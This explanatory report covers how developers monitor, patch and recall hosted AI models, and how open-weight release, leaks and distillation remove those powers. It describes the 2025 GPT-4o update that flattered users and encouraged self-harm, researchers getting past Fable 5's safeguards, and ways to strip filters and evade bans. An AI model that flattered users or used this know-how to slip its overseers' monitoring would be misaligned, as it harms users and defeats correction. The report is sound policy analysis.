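# Open-weight release, distillation and the loss of central monitoring of AI models

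## What can a developer see and change while a model runs only on its servers?

Post-deployment monitoring means observing how people use an AI model and how the model behaves after its release, in order to find harm and act on it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers is well placed to do this. Every request passes through its machines, so it can record the request, refuse it or cut off the sender. If the company publishes the model or someone steals it, the company can't see or block requests to copies running elsewhere. It also can't do so for a rival's model trained on its own model's answers.

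### Weights, and who holds them

The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude consist mainly of weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Running a model means loading its weights onto suitable chips, which use them to compute a response to each request. Anyone who has the weights and the chips can do this without the developer's help or knowledge.

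The chips needed to run a model can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had published, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 in total, not counting servers and electricity. But users can rent such machines from a cloud company, and some small models run on a personal computer.

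A hosted model is one that users can reach only through servers its developer controls or contracts for, while the weights stay private. People use it through a website, an app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes weights. The term applies whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Some people run the model themselves, while others pay a third-party host, a company other than the developer, to run it for them. Anyone with the weights can also modify them, for instance by further training, to produce a derivative. A model's tamper resistance is how well its original safeguards survive deliberate modification.

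Weights sometimes leak, which means they spread without the developer's consent after a theft or a breach of trust by someone with access. Distillation passes on ability without any weights changing hands, because a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. A rival can do the same with answers collected from somebody else's hosted model, and then run the student wherever it likes.

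### One request through a hosted service

Suppose that someone asks a hosted model to write a program that secretly records what another person types.

Each request is tied to an account. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the operator of an API can authenticate users, limit how much they send and block them at any time.

An input filter then examines the text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes filters called classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several run at once during the conversation. If one flags the request as an attempt to make malware, Anthropic can steer the answer away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer altogether.

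Developers train the model to decline risky requests. If it answers anyway, an output filter may catch the answer before the user reads it. OpenAI's help pages for its GPT-5.6 models describe a check that pauses a response, then either lets it continue or tells the user that the content can't be shown. If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that automated systems rate as potentially risky, the check may temporarily run on everything the account sends, whatever the subject.

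A developer can also examine its usage log, the stored record of requests, answers and account details. OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse of its API may contain the prompt, the response and classifier results, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Stored logs can reveal misuse that a developer would miss by scanning each exchange and then discarding it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and that the pattern appears only when someone compares them over time. For example, a single request for a keystroke recorder could come from a computer security student, but forty related requests in two weeks from five accounts that behave alike would be more suspicious. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes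 the same point about people who probe safeguards repeatedly or disguise a threat as routine research. However, both companies have also promised some business customers that the companies' own staff will not see the content.

Developers can also look for patterns across many interactions after they happen. Hierarchical summarisation condenses each interaction into a short summary and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal a concern about an account even when each exchange looks harmless. Another technique groups conversations by topic to show how common a given use is. Analysts at Anthropic also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare internal records with outside material such as industry reports and posts on hacker forums. A threat intelligence team investigates the worst cases, and Anthropic regards it as a safety net for harms that the routine filters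 have missed.

After an investigation, the developer can warn the user, ban the account, or change the service so that the same trick no longer works for anyone. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how much use is dangerous, because it includes every kind of policy breach, even use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the same months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000, roughly one for every ten appeals.

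### Observing, patching and recall

Three separate powers are at work in this process, and each depends on a different fact about where the model runs.

Requests pass through machines that the developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can see what people ask and what the model answers. It can also connect both to an account.

The developer can patch a hosted model because all users share it and only the developer can change it. A patch is a change to a model or its filters that fixes a fault after release. It may be small, such as a new line in the system prompt or an additional classifier, or it may involve retraining the model. Either way, it reaches each user with their next request, and no user can decline it or keep the old version. Solaiman and colleagues list drawbacks of API access, including that a model can change without notice and that monitoring exposes sensitive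 or proprietary data to the company that does it.

A developer can recall a hosted model, ending all use of it, simply by ceasing to offer it, because nobody outside the company has a copy. Recall is much harder for other technology products, since buyers keep the units already sold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

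*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where a model's weights become publicly available. Before that point, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Afterwards, according to Zhang, it can do none of these. It matters for analysis which power a developer has lost, because it can use one without the others. For example, it can patch a fault it learned of from a journalist without using its logs, and it can shut a model down without knowing who was using it.

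### What the logs exposed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, gives a recent example of a developer observing how its models are used. OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran an organization called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that it was publicly presented as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was invented, but it had real local employees, who seem not to have known who they were working for.

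The operators' use of ChatGPT for office work helped expose them. They used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The material covered wage scales and decisions on hiring and firing, which readers of the center's publications could not have seen. OpenAI concluded from it that the group probably controlled the center, as Johnson (2026) explained in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

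OpenAI then checked the operators' claims against events. They had taken credit for some things they did not do, but other claims were at least partly true. The operators reported impersonating a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event. When the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested denying entry to people who professed support for Bandera. In May the group also released a fake audio clip in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that the government would cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

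The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT more directly. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used the model to pitch and polish articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, but many of the articles drew little response. OpenAI thought a firm working for hire was a likely culprit but could not identify one. It rated the Russian effort 5 and the Iranian effort 4 on its six-point scale of impact, where few campaigns rise above 1 or 2.

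The case is good evidence that logs can reveal who runs an operation and what its goals are, which would be hard for outsiders to learn from its output. OpenAI also had some luck. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Russian group's work, as NPR noted, and if the operators had written their memos by hand, or with a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had far less to read. The discovery was also not especially quick, given the monitoring that a hosted service makes possible. A fact-checker had written about one of the group's fake videos in March, seven months before OpenAI announced the bans, although the company may have closed some of the accounts earlier.

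### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators face a similar problem with far poorer records. They approve a medicine based on trials that often include only a few thousand patients, too few to reveal a rare harm. After approval, they rely largely on voluntary reports from doctors and patients. Many harms go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm, so regulators cannot easily calculate how often a harm occurs.

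Voluntary reporting is weakest when a drug makes a common event somewhat more common. The standard example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among the patients who took it. Heart attacks are common in the older people who need painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug.

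The developer of a hosted model has a record of each use, including harmless ones, with the time and the account. When it suspects a problem, it can search that record the same day and change the model for everyone within hours.

A developer's advantage over a drug regulator is limited in two ways. First, the developer sees how its model is used but seldom sees the outcomes, whereas a regulator who receives a report at least knows that somebody fell ill. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' claims of success in its own logs, but it had to look elsewhere to learn which were true. Second, a company can have the evidence and still misread it, particularly when its product is at stake. Missing data explain only part of the rofecoxib delay. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck attributed the difference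 to a protective effect of naproxen.

### The argument from monitoring

The comparison suggests an argument for releasing powerful models before anyone can show that they are safe. It runs as follows:

1. Tests before release miss some harms.
2. A developer that holds the usage logs can find many of the missed harms soon after they begin.
3. Once it has found a harm, the developer can ban the user, patch the model or recall it, and the change takes effect for everyone within hours.
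4. Capable models run where their developers can watch and change them.
5. So society can release capable models after imperfect testing and correct the mistakes as they appear, faster than it does with medicines.

Hardly anyone disputes that tests miss things. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive evaluation it still could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

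The claim that logs reveal harm early has decent support, although the October 2026 case depended partly on the operators' carelessness. The claim about fast correction follows almost directly from how a hosted service works, but it assumes a developer willing to act. It is also stronger for patches than for bans, since a banned user may come back under another name.

Unlike the earlier premises, Premise 4 concerns the world outside the developer's servers, so no improvement in classifiers or log analysis can make it true. One test is coverage, the share of all use, or of all harmful use, that a model's developer can observe. Another is the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, because during that time the ability exists only where someone can watch it. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing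 models and tools already allow, also matters. The premise could hold for the most capable models of a given month and fail for the ones just behind them, which may be good enough for writing propaganda or malware. If OpenAI bans an operator who can download a model that does the same job, the ban barely hinders that operator, and OpenAI can no longer see what the operator does next.

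## What does the developer lose when the weights are published or leaked?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still study, correct or delete its own copy, but this doesn't affect anyone else's. It loses almost all ability to observe the other copies. It keeps a limited ability to correct or remove them, because some users will accept a corrected version and the large model-hosting sites can make a model harder to find.

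### Observation

A hosted model's logs come from the developer's servers, not from the model itself. Weights are a file that somebody can run on their own computer without an internet connection, and the developer's servers don't log that use.

If a developer built a reporting feature into the program it supplies for running the model, anyone who minded would use a different program. The same weights work in others, many of them free and open to editing.

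Input and output filters fail for the same reason. They are separate software, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run them. Casper and colleagues call such tools valuable to include with a release but trivial for users to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted services. Fraudsters won't add them, even if careful businesses do. A model's trained refusals are harder to remove because they are in the weights, although further training can weaken them too.

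Modified copies are also difficult to monitor unless the people who made them upload them, according to *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The developer therefore learns mostly about the versions that people choose to share.

The developer can still see the download count. Gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, but that doesn't mean 3 million people were using it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, describes errors in both directions. The count misses some use because a company can download a model once and serve any number of customers from its own machines, cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users get models from other hubs, such as ModelScope. Bots and automated software tests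 inflate the count by downloading the same files repeatedly, particularly for small models.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had better data than most. They analysed about 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting only one per user per day. Models from before 2023 still looked implausibly popular, partly because software that nobody had updated kept downloading them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloaded a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers tested their code, although hardly anyone used the model. Longpre and colleagues therefore preferred to count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

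*The ATOM Report* considers download counts the most reliable measure of adoption available, and found that other usage data follow the same trends. Download counts are probably good enough to show that one model is far more popular than another, or that Chinese models are gaining ground, but they are nearly useless for finding harm. If a model's downloads double, the developer can't tell whether schools or scammers are responsible, and it has no prompts or answers to check.

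### Patching

Suppose a developer discovers that its open-weight model will explain how to make a poison if the request is written as a chemistry quiz. The developer retrains the model and uploads a corrected version the next day. Software that loads a model by name from a hub usually fetches the current version, so some users get the correction without noticing. Anyone who saved a copy still has the faulty version until they replace the file.

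Derivatives keep the fault too, because their makers started from the old weights. To remove it, each maker would normally have to repeat the additional training on the corrected model and publish the result, though some will have lost interest in the project by then. The derivative's users would then have to switch to the new version.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) describes earlier research on Hugging Face which found that, as a model ages, developers change its weights less often relative to its documentation and configuration. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found different weight files in 67% of major new versions and 48% of minor ones, so users can't reliably tell from a version number whether the weights have changed.

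Open-source software has some of the same problems. Its maintainers can publish a fix but can't install it on other people's computers. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation fixed a serious flaw in Struts, a free toolkit for building websites. The credit bureau Equifax failed to install the fix on one of its systems, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people.

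But Equifax had good reason to install that fix, since the flaw exposed its own systems. Many safety fixes to an AI model protect other people from the user, so somebody who wants help with a poison will keep the version in which the quiz trick works.

Honest users may also keep the old version. In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, to block a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could apply the change to everyone. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, many honest programmers would sensibly have declined the update.

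Fixes can also be harder to transfer to modified versions of a model than to modified versions of ordinary software. A software fix is often a few lines of readable code, which the maintainer of a modified version can copy. Retraining a model can change billions of weights slightly, and nobody can read the changes and pick out the ones that correct the fault. An engineer can try adding the difference between the old and new weights to a modified model, but would then have to test that model again to see whether the fix worked and whether anything else had broken.

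People running a model do want corrections for faults that hurt them, such as insecure code or wrong drug doses. For these faults, open weights compare quite well with a hosted service, because users can fix the model themselves without waiting for the developer. NTIA counts this among the benefits of publishing weights, since more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and write patches.

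### Recall of two hosted models

A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did when it reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began the update on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

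Tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with identifying the behaviour, while OpenAI's account emphasises its own monitoring and user feedback. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. About five days after the first users received the update, nobody could use it.

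The second case was faster and much more contentious. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune's story, Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, is timestamped 12:25 that night, so a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable worldwide within about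 seven hours.

It is debatable whether the government should have issued the order. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found they could do the same. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was.

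The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. It adds that businesses with Fable 5 built into their products could lose service even if all their staff were American. This is a drawback of central control. A shutdown that stops a dangerous user also stops everyone else, and a government can order a company to impose one on weak evidence.

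On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Anthropic restored the model with the new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

The order worked because Anthropic and its contracted cloud companies controlled all access to the model. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who recalled that US attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption software in the 1990s had generally failed. Published weights are similarly hard to restrict. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Amazon demonstration, was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had already published the weights of an earlier model in that series. An order like the one Anthropic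 received could shut down Moonshot's own service, but it couldn't delete the copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

### Recall after publication

If OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b from its Hugging Face page, the copies already downloaded would still work. Anyone with a copy could lawfully upload it again, because OpenAI published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for people who follow its terms. OpenAI acknowledged before the release that it could not add protections later or revoke access.

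Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is an example of a popular model whose original source disappeared. Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing. They trained it on images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection included images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2023) quoted the report's author, David Thiel, who wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, especially versions that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards against it.

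Runway's copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported more than 6 million downloads in the month before the model disappeared in August 2024. That figure probably overstates how much people used it, since automated software keeps downloading older models of this kind. Hugging Face told the magazine that it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported Runway's explanation that this was a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained.

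The model remained on Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images, along with hundreds of derivatives, and it soon returned to Hugging Face. In the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face, the uploader describes the copy as a mirror of Runway's deprecated page and disclaims any connection with the company. *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, also on Hugging Face, points to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so the two files are identical. A hub could use hashes to block exact copies automatically, but the archive also offers the model in a more compact number format, which has a different hash even though the model behaves almost the same.

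Longpre and colleagues ranked models that first appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. A repository named stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second with 2.4% of downloads, just behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Another, with "archive" added to the name, had 1.1%. Given the dates, these were almost certainly new uploads of the 2022 model. Some of the downloads may have come from automated software set to use the new address, because the one-year rule that normally excludes such traffic treats a re-upload as a new model. Still, anyone who wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 a year after Runway withdrew it could easily get it.

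Runway took down its own page, but the licence let other people redistribute the model, and nobody tried very hard to stop them. The model's continued availability is therefore weaker evidence that popular models are hard to recall than a failed campaign by all the major platforms would be.

Recalling a medicine is easier than recalling model weights in one respect, because the tablets already sold get used up or expire. When Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, some patients still had tablets at home, but a bottle lasts a few weeks and the company had stopped supplying more. Running a model doesn't use up its weights, and anyone who has them can make exact copies at almost no cost.

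Models go out of fashion, but people who want one for its lack of safeguards have less reason to switch. The archive describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations behind and gives reasons for preserving it, such as testing older software. Yet according to ABC News, the Stanford researchers had identified this lightly filtered version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, even though newer versions were already available.

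### Removal from hubs and hosts

A recall can be useful without reaching every copy. Most people use whatever is easiest to get, so if the main hubs and hosts all removed a model at the same time, its use might fall sharply even if thousands of copies survived on private disks. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

Some evidence supports this. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined open-weight models that people had modified to remove their safety training. It found that the number of applications using these models depended more on convenience than on how many such models existed. Ollama, software that can download and run a model with a single command, appeared in the documentation of some 43% of the applications, while downloading directly from Hugging Face appeared in only 14%. Supply was also concentrated, with three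 accounts producing 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that made these models practical to run on ordinary computers.

Platforms have even more influence over who can use the largest models. Few people own the $200,000 of processors needed to run a model like Llama 3.1 405B, so most would have to rent machines or use a third-party host, and either provider can refuse them.

10a Labs was pessimistic about removing the originals because other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times. It noted that one of the three large accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models survived elsewhere. This is evidence that the models remain available, but 10a Labs counted repositories and applications and didn't measure how many people gave up when a convenient copy vanished. The objection may therefore still be right about use.

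The objection is good for harms that grow with the number of users. If OpenAI had published the flattering version of GPT-4o and then persuaded the hubs and hosts to replace it, most of the harm would probably have ended, since few people would have sought out a model that gave them bad advice. A teenager trying to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may well give up if the first few searches fail.

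Removal is much less effective against harms that require only a few capable people. A group planning to make a biological weapon needs only one copy of the model, which it can keep on a hard drive from the day of release. Removal also accomplishes little when a similar model is easy to download.

Delay makes removal less effective because people have more time to save copies. Hubs had offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 for nearly two years before Runway withdrew it. Even a successful removal doesn't restore the developer's ability to monitor use, because anyone still using the model will be running a private copy, which won't appear even in the download counts.

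### Leaks

A leak spreads weights just as irreversibly as publication does, but the developer doesn't choose the moment or the version.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

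A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. Users noticed that it was unusually good and wrote like Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee at one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He took it lightly and suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Hobbyists soon converted the file into a form they could train further and built derivatives from it.

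Neither leak required a break-in. Both developers had given the weights to outsiders they trusted, and a single breach of that trust was enough.

A company that plans to publish a model's weights can first keep dangerous material out of the training data and find out what the model would do if someone tried to misuse it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this copy stayed below the level it classes as high risk. Meta had prepared LLaMA for researchers, so the model that leaked was a raw one, without training to refuse harmful requests. When Meta chose to publish Llama 2 in July 2023, it included chat versions that it had trained and tested for safety. It also published raw versions, which people could use to avoid the refusals, but ordinary users at least had a safer model to start from.

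A company that never expects to publish its weights has less reason to prepare in this way. It can put much of its protection on the server, where it can improve the filters at any time, but a thief who copies the weights doesn't get that protection. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would have them without the classifiers. The result would be much closer to Mythos 5, though some trained refusals might remain. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

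The developer may not know that its weights have been stolen. After an open release, everyone knows that the model is available, so banks and software companies can prepare for what it can do. A government that steals weights has good reason to keep both the theft and the weights to itself. Keeping the weights private limits the number of people who can misuse the model, so a secret theft could be less harmful than a public leak or considerably more harmful, depending on the thief.

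A leak leaves the developer better off than publication does in one respect, because the developer hasn't given anyone a licence. It can still demand that hubs and hosts remove the model, and established companies will hesitate to build products on it. In March 2023, GitHub, a site for sharing code, took down a tool for downloading LLaMA after a copyright complaint from Meta, but the model file continued to circulate on BitTorrent.

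## How does distillation copy a model, and who can monitor the copy?

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose control of much of what its model can do, because rivals can train another model, called a student, on its answers. The developer may notice rivals collecting the answers, but it can't see what anyone later does with the student.

### From prompts to a trained student

A developer that wants to distil a model first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student learns, since answers to programming questions teach it little about law. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers might send that prompt once, but someone who sends tens of thousands of variations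 is probably building a training set.

The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. It usually discards bad answers, which is easy for code that it can run and harder for essays. It then trains the student on the rest. The student has normally already learned language from a large body of ordinary text, so this last stage adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more likely in response to the same prompts.

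Distillation can use a small amount of data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes the project.

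A teacher can also help train a model without supplying answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. A developer can use the teacher to write the tasks or score the attempts.

### Matching probabilities and matching text

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the desired behaviour. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The most informative kind of distillation compares all these probabilities:

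Loss (probabilities) = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ T(v | cₙ) × (log T(v | cₙ) − log S(v | cₙ))

N is the number of token positions in the training text, and n is one of those positions. The context cₙ consists of the prompt and all the tokens before position n. For each token v in the vocabulary, T(v | cₙ) is the teacher's probability and S(v | cₙ) is the student's. Σ means a sum, and log is the natural logarithm. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses this loss and a version that swaps the teacher and student.

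A simpler loss needs only the teacher's text:

Loss (text) = −(1/N) Σₙ log S(yₙ | cₙ)

Here yₙ is the token the teacher wrote at position n. The loss falls as the student gives that token a higher probability.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and everything else 4%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. If "everything else" counts as one token, the first loss is about 0.38, and training on it moves all three of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With the second loss, the teacher writes one word, probably "Canberra", in which case the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training on that word raises the student's probability for "Canberra" but gives the student no information about how likely "Sydney" should be.

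The student does get that information eventually, because the teacher writes "Sydney" in about 6 of every 100 samples. Averaged over many samples, the text loss equals the probability loss plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimises both. But training on text takes far more samples to reach that student than training on probabilities does.

Outsiders normally use the text loss because hosted services send them text. Some services also return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but not for the whole vocabulary. Using text also avoids a mismatch between models from different companies, which split words into tokens differently. When Tang and colleagues paired models from different families, they could compare probabilities only for the tokens that the two vocabularies shared. A company that distils its own model has all the probabilities and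 can often use the same vocabulary for the original and the copy.

### A new model with its own faults

A stolen copy of Claude's weights gives the same range of answers as the original, and a trick that gets past the original's trained refusals will work on the copy too. A student model made by distillation has different weights from its teacher and often a different size and design. It resembles the teacher on the subjects covered by the prompts used in distillation, but elsewhere its behavior depends on what its own developer taught it. It may therefore get a drug dose wrong that the teacher gets right, or resist a trick that works on the teacher.

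Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run, but according to AsiaOne's report, it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

A student model is hard to trace. Model hubs can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, but a student's file is different from the teacher's. Investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such as output that names the teacher as the model being used. This is weak evidence, because any model may have learned the name from the large amount of chatbot-written text on the public web.

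### The campaigns in Anthropic's logs

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies on politically sensitive subjects |
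| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It found that the three companies had reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models and spread the traffic over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

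Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, payment details and other data attached to the requests. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot data to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

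Anthropic later reported much larger figures. It told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two figures can't be added together because the periods overlap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, covered cases from hacking to fraud, but only a distillation case involved the company's most capable class of models.

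*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours stronger protection of American models, cautions that the provider's counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. Readers can also learn little from the counts about how much a student model improved. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February report, but its 150,000 exchanges were still thirty times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected.

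The accused companies have said little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported the February accusation without a reply from any of them. He also found many commenters who thought Anthropic was in a poor position to complain, since it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. When US agencies repeated and widened the charge in September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance.

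### A common practice

Distillation is an open and accepted practice, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training a competing system without its consent.

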